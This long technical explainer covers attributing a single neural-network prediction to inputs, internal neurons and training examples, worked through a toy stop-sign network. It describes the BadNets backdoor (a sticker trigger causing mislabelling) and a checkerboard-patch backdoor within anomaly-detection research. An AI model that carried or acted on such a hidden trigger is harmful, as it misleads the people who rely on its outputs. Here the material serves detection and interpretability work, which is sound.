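# Explaining a single model prediction with neuron activations and feature attributions, and comparing it with training examples

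## What is asked about one prediction

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Given an image, the network might return a label; given the beginning of a sentence, it might return the next word. Explaining a single prediction means working out what the network computed a particular output from, given a particular input. This is narrower than understanding the whole network, and it differs from checking whether the output is right. A network may correctly label a photograph "stop sign" because of the red octagon in the middle or because of a sticker in the corner, and anyone who relies on the label will usually want to know which.

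### Neurons, activations and scores

A network's units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. A neuron multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input. A common function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into 0. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, a proposal for monitoring networks in automated driving, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) call a neuron activated when its value is above zero and suppressed when ReLU has set it to zero.

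The last layer of an image classifier produces one score per class, and the last layer of a language model produces one for each word piece that could come next. A final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Explanations usually start from the score rather than the probability, because the probability of "stop sign" can rise when its score hasn't changed but the scores of other classes have fallen.

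The training set is the collection of examples used to set the network's weights. Training measures how wrong the network's output is on an example, which is called the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It finds that direction with a gradient, the rate at which one number changes as another changes slightly. Gradient-based explanations keep the weights fixed and measure how fast the score changes as an input or an activation changes.

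A network with three inputs and two neurons can show most of the difficulties and is small enough to check by hand. Its inputs are the redness r, octagon outline o and sticker s in a picture of a road sign, each from 0 to 1. The neurons are h1 = ReLU(r + o − 1) and h2 = ReLU(s), and the score for "stop sign" is f = 2·h1 + 1.5·h2. The first neuron stays at 0 until r + o exceeds 1, so neither redness nor outline can activate it alone, and the second always equals s.

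The gradient of f is 2 with respect to h1 and 1.5 with respect to h2, whatever the input. Cheng and colleagues point out that the gradient for any neuron in the layer just before the output is the weight connecting it to the output, provided no further nonlinear function follows. One layer further back, the gradient depends on the input. When r + o is well below 1, the first neuron is at 0 and stays there if the sign gets slightly redder, and the gradient of the score with respect to redness is also 0.

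### Two inputs, almost one score

Input A is (1, 1, 0), a fully red, perfect octagon with no sticker. Input B is (0.9, 0.3, 1), a red, only slightly octagonal object with a sticker.

| | r | o | s | h1 | h2 | 2·h1 | 1.5·h2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

A gets its whole score from the red octagon, while B gets 1.5 of its 1.9, or 79%, from the sticker. Setting s to 0 in B lowers the score to 0.4. Someone who sees only the last column will miss this difference and treat the two signs alike. Checking whether the label is correct isn't enough either, because B may well be a real stop sign with a branch in front of it, and the label would then be correct even though it depends mostly on the sticker. The task is to detect the difference between A and B without being told in advance to look for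 stickers.

Researchers built networks of this kind for *BadNets* (2017), deliberately training three traffic-sign detectors to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a mark about the size of a Post-it note. The detectors were about as accurate on clean images as a normally trained one, so they would have passed ordinary validation tests, but they mislabelled more than 90% of the marked stop signs. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, a detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The researchers also found neurons in the last convolutional layer that responded specifically to the mark, much as h2 does. The small network differs in that its sticker raises the stop-sign score, which supports a plausible label instead of changing a correct label to a wrong one.

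### Three questions about B

One can ask which parts of the input (r, o or s) drove B's score, which internal units (h1 or h2) carried it, and whether the model has produced similar outputs for similar reasons before.

The first two call for attribution, which gives each part a number for how much it contributed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, distinguishes attribution from two looser terms, interpretability and explanation. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure, and explanation covers every sort of justification, including rules and similar examples. Attribution to inputs and attribution to internal units developed in separate research communities, but Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic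 Interpretability* that they share techniques: changing something and watching the output, taking a gradient, or fitting a simple linear model to the network's behaviour nearby. Even so, answering one question may not answer the other. In the small network, one neuron is dedicated to the sticker, so one answer nearly gives the other. In a large network, thousands of pixels feed each unit, and a list of important pixels doesn't show what the network computed from them.

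Both kinds of answer describe the network, not the world outside it. According to the survey, a causal effect is what would happen to the prediction if someone intervened on a feature from outside, and most attribution methods do not compute that. Setting s to 0 in B leaves r unchanged, but peeling the sticker off the actual sign may uncover red paint. If r then rises to 1, the new score is 0.6 instead of 0.4.

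The question of precedent is more recent. Cheng and colleagues asked whether a decision is "supported by prior similarities in training". In their example, a network classifies a scooter as a car, but with a pattern of active neurons that none of the stored car images had produced. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, presents a more general version. It describes a hypothetical model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. Normally the model predicts a diamond on camera because the diamond is still there. If someone has tampered with the cameras, it may predict the same picture for another reason. The question is whether the model makes a new prediction for the normal reason.

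ARC distinguishes detecting unusual processing from detecting strange inputs, because a model may handle a strange input in the usual way or an innocuous input in an unusual way. For example, a language model asked whether at least one of two statements is true may answer "yes" because of the first statement or because of the second.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make the question computable. They collect a small set of trusted samples on which the model is known to behave normally, then test whether any of them can explain the new output. If none can, they flag the output. In their opening example, a classifier labels an image "airplane" either because it has the features of an airplane or because it contains a checkerboard patch that an attacker trained the classifier to associate with that label.

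Any such answer depends on the reference set, the stored examples used for comparison. Suppose the training data included a thousand stickered signs labeled "stop sign", and all of them are in the reference set. Then there are many precedents for B, and it will pass the comparison. This shows that the grounds for the prediction are familiar, but a person has to judge whether they are good, partly by choosing which examples to trust.

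### A strong activation may contribute nothing

A neuron can have a high activation without affecting the prediction, so listing the most active neurons can give a wrong answer to the question about internal units. For example, suppose the small network has a third neuron, h3 = ReLU(5r), with an outgoing weight of 0. For input A its activation is 5, five times that of h1, but deleting it changes no score. In a real classifier, such a neuron might matter a good deal to another class, such as "fire engine", and not at all to "stop sign".

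The size of an activation also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we replace h1 with ReLU(2(r + o − 1)) and halve its outgoing weight from 2 to 1, every activation of that neuron doubles, but f stays the same for every input. The contribution, activation times weight, is 2 for input A under both versions, which is one reason to prefer reporting it.

*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the most active units in a language model can differ greatly from those estimated to affect its answer most. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations with a few active units out of a very large number (131,000 here), in the hope that each unit stands for one recognisable thing. Google's Gemma 2 9B Instruct answered questions about a passage of text, and the researchers kept the questions it got right. On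 average, about 103 of the autoencoder's units were active per question. The researchers ranked these units by activation, and then by activation times gradient, which estimates how much the answer's score would fall if the unit were set to zero. Only 18% of the units in the top half of the first ranking were also in the top half of the second.

That figure slightly overstates the gap, because the second ranking includes only units that push towards the answer, so a unit that fires strongly but pushes against it counts as having no effect. Switching units off gives better evidence. With the single most active unit set to zero, the model still reproduced 94.8% of its answers exactly, compared with 80.5% for the unit with the largest estimated effect. With the top ten units set to zero, the figures were 91.8% and 51.2%. The second ranking estimates the effect of removing a unit, so it would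 be expected to do well on this test, but removing the most active units changed surprisingly few answers.

### Resembling a training example, and having been shaped by it

The question about precedent can confuse similarity with influence. If B's activations, (0.2, 1), lie close to those of some training image, the network represents the two images similarly, but this does not show whether the training image affected B's score. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of influence from the statistical literature, where an example's influence is how the model's behaviour would change if one removed that example and retrained the model.

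How much a training image influences B's score can differ from how closely it resembles B. If the training set contained blue, square signs with stickers and the wrong label "stop sign", those images helped raise the sticker neuron's weight to 1.5. They therefore influenced B's score, even though they share neither its colour nor its shape. Now suppose an image that looks just like B appears in the training set twice. Removing one copy may change B's score very little, because the other is still there.

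Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether the sentences that state a fact are also the ones that most influence a model's prediction of it. They used a language model with 8 billion parameters and searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for those supporting each of 5,415 facts, such as the country in which a college stands. A classical keyword search returned a sentence stating the fact in its top ten results for 77% of the facts, compared with 50% for their own method, TrackStar, which compares gradients. They then trained the model for one more step on each retrieved sentence and measured the change in its probability for the right answer. Sentences from keyword search raised that probability by 0.41% on average, and TrackStar's raised it by 0.90%. Even the sentences that the dataset lists as stating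 the fact raised it by only 0.52%.

The test uses one extra step at the end of training as a substitute for removing an example from the start. This suits a method that uses gradients, so the factor of 2.2 probably makes TrackStar look somewhat better than it is. That bias is less likely to explain the order of the results. On average, the text that states a fact is not the text that affects the model most, though the researchers found that the two kinds of text matched more closely as models grew and trained for longer.

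Writers sometimes describe training examples that are similar to an input as influencing its prediction. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) find the training images whose activations in one layer of a trained image classifier are nearest to those of a new image, and describe them as examples that influence the prediction. This is true of their system in a limited sense, since they replace the end of the network with a vote among those neighbours. For the original classifier, the method shows only that the images have similar activations in one layer. The images it finds also depend on the layer. For a picture of a blue car, early layers returned images with similar colours, while middle layers returned cars with a similar front.

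Whether B has precedent therefore depends on whether the grounds for the prediction resemble those for training examples, not on whether the pictures look alike. Finding which examples taught the network to use stickers requires measuring their influence. Doing this exactly would take one retraining per training example, so in practice people use estimates such as influence functions, which have limits. Sindlinger and colleagues filtered a chosen grammatical pattern or fact out of a corpus to establish which sentences the model had learned it from. The examples that scored as influential were relevant on average but often lacked the pattern or fact.

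### The order of the work

Explaining a prediction like B starts with choosing the score to explain, which here is f. For a language model, this means choosing which word piece of the answer to explain, and different choices lead to different explanations. Attribution then splits f among r, o and s, for which the standard methods are integrated gradients and Shapley values. It also splits f among h1 and h2, which here takes one multiplication each.

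An attribution can mislead, so the next step is to test it by removing what it marks as important and checking whether the score falls by the expected amount. In B, setting h2 to 0 lowers the score by exactly 1.5, but the match is rarely this exact in larger networks. Only after this test is it worth comparing B's activations or contributions with those of trusted examples, either one at a time or through a prototype, which is a typical vector for the class. The comparison yields a deviation score, which measures how far B lies from the reference set. Someone then has to choose a threshold and decide whether predictions beyond it are sent to a person or only logged.

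## Attributing the output to parts of the input

Attribution to the input divides B's score of 1.9 among redness r, outline o and sticker s. Four common methods, all computed correctly, divide it in four different ways. The differences come from the user's choices, made knowingly or not: which score to explain, what counts as one input feature, which baseline stands for an absent feature, and which method to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that an attribution has meaning only relative to such choices, and that people looking at the heat map rarely see them.

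### The score and the features

For a classifier, the output to attribute is usually the score of the predicted class, but the difference between two classes' scores is sometimes more useful. Suppose the small network also had a "speed limit" score, g = 1.5·h2. On B, the sticker would add 1.5 to both scores, so it would explain why each is high but not why "stop sign" scores higher. In an attribution of f − g, the sticker gets 0 and the red octagon gets the whole difference. Most of the methods below are linear, so the attributions for f − g equal those for f minus those for g.

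Unlike B, a photograph doesn't come with its features already defined. A single pixel rarely matters much, so people often group pixels into patches or regions. XRAI, for example, averages the attributions of the pixels in each region. Grouping can change the result as well as the look of the picture, as the discussion of occlusion below shows.

### The baseline

An attribution compares the input with a baseline b, whose value for feature i is bᵢ. A common default is all zeros, which for an image means a black picture. Black parts of the object then get no credit, because they do not differ from the baseline. An alternative is the average training image, although for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this average is a uniform grey. The user can also choose a blurred copy of the input, or compute attributions against many real training examples and average the results.

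For B, the all-zero baseline is an object with no redness, outline or sticker, and the network's score for it is 0. A method satisfies completeness if its attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), which is 1.9 here.

### Gradient times input

This method, which writers usually credit to Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), multiplies each feature by the gradient of the score with respect to it:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

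This method takes one forward pass (running the network on the input) and one backward pass (computing the gradients). At B, h1 is active, so the gradients are 2, 2 and 1.5. The attributions are 1.8 for redness, 0.6 for outline and 1.5 for the sticker. Redness has the largest attribution, and the three add up to 3.9, more than twice the score.

The method wrongly treats the gradient at B as if it held all the way down to zero. In B, r + o is 1.2, and only the 0.2 above h1's threshold of 1 raised the score, but the method multiplies all 0.9 of the redness by the full rate of 2. This amounts to leaving out the constant −1 inside h1. The outgoing weight of 2 turns that constant into −2, which accounts for the difference between 3.9 and 1.9. Redness ranks highest because its attribution includes none of this −2. A variant called FullGrad computes the constants' contributions and adds them back,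 which corrects the total.

A gradient can also miss a feature completely. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Since x is the only input, it accounts for the whole increase in score between the baseline x = 0 and x = 2. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, and so is gradient times input. This violates sensitivity, which requires a feature to get a nonzero attribution if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and have different scores. The survey gives a smooth version, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, where the score has risen by 0.993 but the gradient is only 0.034.

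### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2014) slid a patch over an image and recorded how the prediction changed at each position. In general, occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value and measures the drop:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to bᵢ)

This method needs no gradients, only one forward pass for the original input and one more for each feature or patch. Setting r to 0 in B switches h1 off, because 0.3 is below the threshold of 1, and the score falls by 0.4. Setting o to 0 has the same effect, and removing the sticker lowers the score by 1.5, so the attributions are 0.4 for r, 0.4 for o and 1.5 for the sticker.

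These add up to 2.3 because occlusion counts the 0.4 from h1 twice, giving the full amount to both redness and outline since both are necessary for it. If the user treats "red octagon" as a single feature, the attributions are 0.4 and 1.5, which add up to the correct total of 1.9. Redundancy causes the opposite error. If B had two stickers and either one were enough to activate h2 fully, removing one would change nothing, so both would get 0 even though removing both would lower the output by 1.5.

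### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed following the gradient along the whole way from the baseline to the input, instead of measuring it only at the end. The procedure moves from b to x in a straight line, averages each feature's gradient along the line, and multiplies the average by how far the feature moved:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

On the way from zero to B, r + o equals 1.2α, which passes 1 when α = 5/6. The gradient for both redness and outline is therefore 0 for the first five sixths of the line and 2 for the last sixth, an average of 1/3. Redness gets 0.9/3 = 0.3 and outline gets 0.3/3 = 0.1. The sticker's gradient is 1.5 throughout, so it gets 1.5. These add up to 1.9, the change in output from zero to B. This property is called completeness, and the fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees it for any function with an integrable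 gradient along the line. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for half the line and 0 for the other half, so x gets 2 × 0.5 = 1.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. With 20 evenly spaced points ending at B, h1 is active at four of them, and the attributions are 0.36, 0.12 and 1.5. Their sum, 1.98, is 0.08 above the exact total, which shows that more points are needed. With 300 points, the first two attributions are exactly 0.3 and 0.1. With one point, at B itself, the method is the same as gradient times input.

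### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied the idea to predictions under the name SHAP. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, and let d be the number of features. Then:

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

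The fraction is the probability that, if the features arrive in random order, exactly those in S arrive before i. So a feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when it arrives. In B, redness adds nothing if it arrives before the outline and 0.4 if it arrives after. Each happens in half of the orders, so redness gets 0.2, and so does the outline. The sticker adds 1.5 in every order, so it gets 1.5.

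Integrated gradients and Shapley values both assign a total of 0.4 to the red octagon, but they divide it differently between redness and outline. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, along which redness changes three times as much as the outline, so redness gets three times the credit. Shapley values treat each feature as either present or absent, and they split the credit evenly because neither feature changes the output without the other. The 3-to-1 split makes more sense if the user wants to credit a feature for how much of it there is, and the even split makes more sense if they only care whether it is there.

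Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable participants get equal shares, a participant who never changes anything gets 0, and the rule is linear. This is a strong argument for the rule, but it doesn't determine what v(S) should be, because a network can't run with a feature missing. The calculation above replaces missing features with zeros. Another method replaces them with values from random training examples, regardless of the other features. A third averages only over cases that match the features present. The third method avoids unrealistic inputs. If nearly every red object in the training data is an octagon, then "red with no outline" hardly ever occurs, and the network's output for it is not very informative. For this reason, Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the third method for risk management. Janzing, Minorics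 and Blöbaum reject it for almost all uses because it confuses association with causation. The survey doesn't favor any version, and recommends that papers name the one they compute.

The exact calculation needs 2^d evaluations of v, which is 8 for B and more than a million for 20 features, so for larger inputs people sample random orders instead. For ensembles of decision trees, a faster algorithm called TreeSHAP computes the exact values.

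### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) fitted a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. LIME switches random sets of features off, runs the network on each altered input, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. It chooses the linear model g that minimises:

Σ over altered inputs z of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

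Here π(z) is the weight for closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the number of terms in the linear model small. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

B has only eight possible altered inputs, so one can fit them all. With equal weights and no penalty, the coefficients are 0.2, 0.2 and 1.5 and the constant is −0.1. The fitted model predicts 1.8 for B instead of 1.9, because a linear model can't represent two features that only work together. If almost all the weight is on B and the three inputs with one feature removed, the coefficients approach occlusion's 0.4, 0.4 and 1.5. So the credit the two features get depends on the weighting, and the data don't determine which weighting is right. Lundberg and Lee found a weighting that makes the coefficients equal the Shapley values, and their KernelSHAP method uses it to estimate those values by regression. LIME needs one forward pass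 per altered input. For large inputs it uses only a random sample of the altered inputs, so two runs can give different answers.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach and colleagues (2015), starts with the score at the output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each input contributed to each neuron's sum. If Rⱼ is the share of neuron j and wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to neuron j, the basic rule is:

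Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

In B, the shares of h1 and h2 are 0.4 and 1.5. Redness contributes 0.9 to h1's sum and the outline contributes 0.3, so redness gets 0.3 of h1's 0.4 and the outline gets 0.1, the same as with integrated gradients. The results match because the network has one hidden layer and both neurons are at 0 at the baseline. They generally don't match in deeper networks. The match also requires leaving the constant −1 out of the contributors. If it is included, h1's sum is 0.2, and the shares are 1.8 for redness, 0.6 for the outline and −2 for the constant. Dropping the constant's share then gives gradient times input again. LRP takes one forward and one backward pass. Other versions of the rule add a small number to the denominator, because a sum near zero would otherwise make the shares very large.

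Selvaraju and colleagues (2017) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, in which a layer computes the same neuron at every position of an image and so produces one map of activations per neuron. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each map, uses the average as the map's weight, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

heat at position p = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(p)), where αₖ is the average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over all positions

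Suppose the small network computed h1 and h2 at every position of the picture and added up the results. Grad-CAM would show a heat of 0.4 at the octagon and 1.5 at the sticker. It could not separate redness from outline, since both are in the same place, but the map may be enough to tell whether the network relied on something in the corner. Grad-CAM takes only one forward and one backward pass. However, its map is coarser than the image, and the final ReLU hides evidence against the class. Averaging the gradient over positions can also highlight places that did not raise the score, so a variant called HiResCAM multiplies gradient and activation position by position instead.

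### The same input under six methods

| Method | r | o | s | Sum | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Occlusion | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1 forward pass per feature, plus 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| Shapley values | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 to the power d evaluations, or a sample |
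| LIME, equal weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1 forward pass per altered input |
| LRP, basic rule | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |

All six methods give the sticker 1.5, because it acts alone and its effect is proportional to its size. They disagree only about redness and outline, which interact. The main question about B is whether the sticker or the octagon produced the label, and five of the six methods give the same answer. Checking the sum would have caught the sixth, whose attributions don't add up. In a large network, though, most features interact, and the methods usually agree less.

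### Changing the baseline

With input A, the perfect stop sign, as the baseline instead of zeros, the attributions have to sum to −0.1, the difference between B's score and A's score of 2. Integrated gradients gives −0.2 for redness, −1.4 for outline and 1.5 for the sticker. Occlusion and Shapley values give the same numbers, because h1 stays active everywhere between A and B and the function is therefore linear there.

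The attribution to redness has changed from 0.3 to −0.2, though the network and the input are the same. B's redness helped a little compared with nothing, but it counts against B when the comparison is a real stop sign, which is slightly redder. The second set of numbers is probably more useful to someone inspecting B, because it shows that B lost 1.4 through its poor outline and that a sticker made up for the loss. Such sign changes are common in practice. The survey cites work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which an all-zero baseline and an average baseline could disagree on the sign of most features for the same model and input.

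### Language models: a sequence of outputs

A language model writes its answer one token (word piece) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a 300-token answer has 300 scores to explain.

The simplest option is to explain a single output token. In one of their tests in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) explain the first token of the answer. The inputs join an irrelevant piece of a story to a science passage that contains the answer. In one example, a woman returns to her village after a storm, the next sentence is about photosynthesis happening mainly in leaves, and the question is where photosynthesis happens. Explaining the first token works well when the answer is "leaves", but badly for a long chain of reasoning, whose first token may be "Let".

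*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the whole response. Its score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The method computes this score twice for the same stored response, first with the original prompt and then with a copy in which an end-of-sequence marker replaces every token to be explained. It then divides the difference between the two scores among the prompt's tokens.

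DeltaTrace goes backwards through the network once, like an ordinary gradient calculation, but replaces each gradient with the slope between the two runs. In the small network with the all-zero baseline, h1's sum rises from −1 to 0.2 while its output rises from 0 to 0.2, so the slope is 0.2/1.2 = 1/6. Multiplying this by the outgoing weight of 2 gives 1/3. Redness then gets 0.3 and outline gets 0.1, the same scores that integrated gradients gives with 300 steps. In the flat example, the slope is 1/2 instead of 0, and x gets the full credit of 1.

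When a network multiplies two quantities that both changed, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally between them. Attention, the step in which a language model weights information from earlier tokens, involves such multiplications. Shapley values split the red octagon's 0.4 in the same way.

The attributions are signed and add up to the measured difference. In one of the paper's examples, a passage names a playwright, William Shakespeare, and a composer, William Walton. An attribution has to credit the question's phrase "the author of the play" as well as the name, since the phrase determines which name is right. HETA's scores can't be negative, so they can't show that a word made the answer less likely.

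Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 1,243 examples from 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks, using Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Their main test masks the highest-ranked tokens first and measures how quickly the response's probability falls. DeltaTrace did best on 10 tasks. On the three tasks that ask for several keys at once, it did worse than FlashTrace, an earlier method for long responses. The gap was widest with eight keys, where DeltaTrace scored 0.43 and FlashTrace 0.35 (lower is better). The test masks tokens with the same marker that DeltaTrace uses as its baseline, which probably helps DeltaTrace. A separate test checked whether the top-ranked sentences included every fact needed to answer a question that combines several. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for attention, succeeded on 42 of 48 questions, and DeltaTrace succeeded on 41.

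### Tokens, sentences and documents

A single token is often too small to be of interest. Because DeltaTrace's attributions add up, a user can compute them per token and then sum them over sentences or documents.

*ContextCite* (2024) chooses the units of attribution beforehand, dividing the context into sources and the response into sentences. It removes various sources and fits a linear model to the changes in each sentence's probability, much as LIME does. The fit assumes that only a few sources matter for any one sentence, so it needs few removals. Removing a whole sentence is also more likely to leave readable text than removing a word piece.

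Agents work through many turns and call tools, so the useful unit of input may be a stretch of text in an earlier turn. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an output to such a stretch, then traces that stretch to its own sources, and continues until it reaches text from the user or the system prompt.

A source of any of these sizes can get little credit because the model didn't need it. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that removing important sentences has a limited effect under every method it tested, since models can produce plausible text from what they learned in training. As in the two-sticker problem, the same information can be available in two places, here the input and the model's weights.

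### Baselines for text

A word has no obvious neutral replacement. Zero vectors and end-of-sequence markers rarely or never appear in the middle of a prompt during training, so part of the measured effect may come from the unusual input.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a baseline by replacing a prompt token with every token in the model's vocabulary in turn. They weight each replacement by the probability the model assigns it in that position, given the rest of the prompt. The attribution is the logarithm of the response's probability with the original token divided by its weighted average probability over the replacements. If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the attribution is log 3, or about 1.1. A negative value means that the response is less probable with the original token than it is on average with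 the replacements.

One negative attribution helped improve a prompt. A small Llama model read a passage about the Cassini space probe under the heading "Passage" and was asked when the probe was launched. Its answer contained the right year, 1997, but rambled. The second half of "Passage" had a negative attribution, and the model gave the ending of "Sentence" a higher probability in that position. When the researchers changed the heading to "Sentence", the model answered more coherently. In most comparisons with five established methods, the researchers' method scored better or about as well, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only seven prompts and models with under 2 billion parameters.

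### Cost

To avoid a baseline, this method runs the model once for every entry in the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, at every position of the prompt. Shilpika and colleagues suggest trying only the most probable replacements, but have not tested this. Other methods that alter tokens need less compute but are still slow. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing, which sets token representations to zero, needs many forward passes, and that ReAgent needs a second language model to propose plausible replacements. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) proposes learning to read attributions from the model's attention weights because ContextCite has to fit a new linear model for each example.

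Attention weights take the least extra computation of any candidate, because the model already computes them. But the survey cites experiments in which very different attention weights led to nearly the same prediction, so raw weights are a poor explanation on their own. HETA uses them only to filter two other quantities: the curvature of the log-probability, which is meant for places where the gradient is zero, and the change in the model's predictions when a token is masked. In the flat example, the curvature is also zero at x = 2, so the attribution there would have to come from masking.

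On one benchmark with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 on a faithfulness measure, compared with 2.05 for the next best method. The paper's scores on another measure call for caution because they go up to 5.1, although the measure can't exceed 1 by definition. HETA took 455 seconds per 1,000 examples of 512 tokens and 1,230 seconds per 1,000 examples of 2,048 tokens. Splitting the longer inputs into overlapping windows cut that to 690 seconds, with some loss of quality.

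DeltaTrace needs two forward runs and one backward pass, however many tokens it explains. In a comparison on 16 examples, it took 11.4 seconds, against 12.2 for FlashTrace, and used slightly less memory. The experiments for *Tokengeist* used about 117 hours of GPU time for 86,208 attribution runs, or nearly 5 seconds per run. That is a reasonable time to spend on a prediction someone has already decided to inspect, but attributing every output of a busy system would take a lot of GPU time.

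## Attributing the output to neurons and other internal features

An attribution to the input shows that the sticker supplied most of B's score, but not how the network used the sticker to produce the label. Dividing the same score among internal units shows part of that process. In the small network, multiplying each activation by its outgoing weight gives h1 and h2 attributions of (2, 0) for input A and (0.4, 1.5) for input B. In a large network, further layers lie between most neurons and the score, so there are several ways to measure what a neuron contributed. Researchers also disagree about whether neurons are the right units.

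### Measuring a unit's contribution

The cheapest method is gradient times input moved inside the network. If v(x) is a unit's activation on input x, its attribution is:

φᵥ = v(x) · ∂f/∂v

One forward and one backward pass give this number for every unit at once, and for B the result is the exact (0.4, 1.5).

Activation times gradient, like gradient times input, fails where the score has levelled off. Suppose the small network capped its score at 1, so that the output was F = min(f, 1). B's uncapped score is 1.9, so both gradients are 0 and the attributions are (0, 0), even though the two neurons together produced the score.

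Neuron conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed in 2018, applies integrated gradients to a hidden unit, counting only the change in the score that passes through that unit:

φᵥ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂v) · (∂v/∂xᵢ) dα

On the line from zero to B, the sticker neuron rises steadily and brings the score to its cap two thirds of the way along. The octagon neuron activates only after five sixths, when the score can no longer rise. Conductance is therefore 0 for the octagon neuron and 1 for the sticker neuron, which adds up to F. The octagon neuron gets 0 only because it activates late on this line.

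Layer-wise relevance propagation works here unmodified if we stop it at the hidden layer instead of continuing to the input. It divides the capped score of 1 between the neurons in proportion to what each added to the sum, 0.4 and 1.5, which gives (0.21, 0.79).

Activation patching measures an activation's effect by replacing it rather than by taking a gradient. It runs the network on two inputs, then reruns it on one of them with a single activation replaced by its value from the other. With the uncapped score, patching A's value of h2, which is 0, into B lowers the score from 1.9 to 0.4. Patching in A's value of h1, which is 1, instead raises it to 3.5. Compared with A, the sticker neuron therefore contributed 1.5 to B's score and the octagon neuron contributed −1.6. These sum to −0.1, which is B's score minus A's. The result depends on the replacement value, which serves as a baseline.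 Replacing each activation with 0 gives (0.4, 1.5), as before. Many researchers instead use the unit's average over a dataset (mean ablation), because the unit may never be 0 in normal use.

An advantage of patching is that it measures the network's actual output after the change, with no approximation. It can still understate a unit's role, as occlusion does with two redundant stickers. With the cap in place, setting h1 to 0 leaves F at 1, and setting h2 to 0 lowers F only to 0.4, which h1 still supplies. The attributions are therefore 0 for h1 and 0.6 for h2, although setting both to 0 removes the whole score.

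| Method, on B with the score capped at 1 and a zero baseline | h1 | h2 | Sum | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Neuron conductance | 0 | 1 | 1 | many forward and backward passes |
| Relevance propagation | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Activation patching with zeros | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 forward pass per unit, plus 1 |

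Patching is also expensive. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open language model, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 for each token. Patching each of them on a ten-token prompt would take 4.6 million runs. Attribution patching estimates all the results together by assuming that the gradient stays constant while the activation changes:

effect of replacing v with v′ ≈ (v′ − v) · ∂f/∂v

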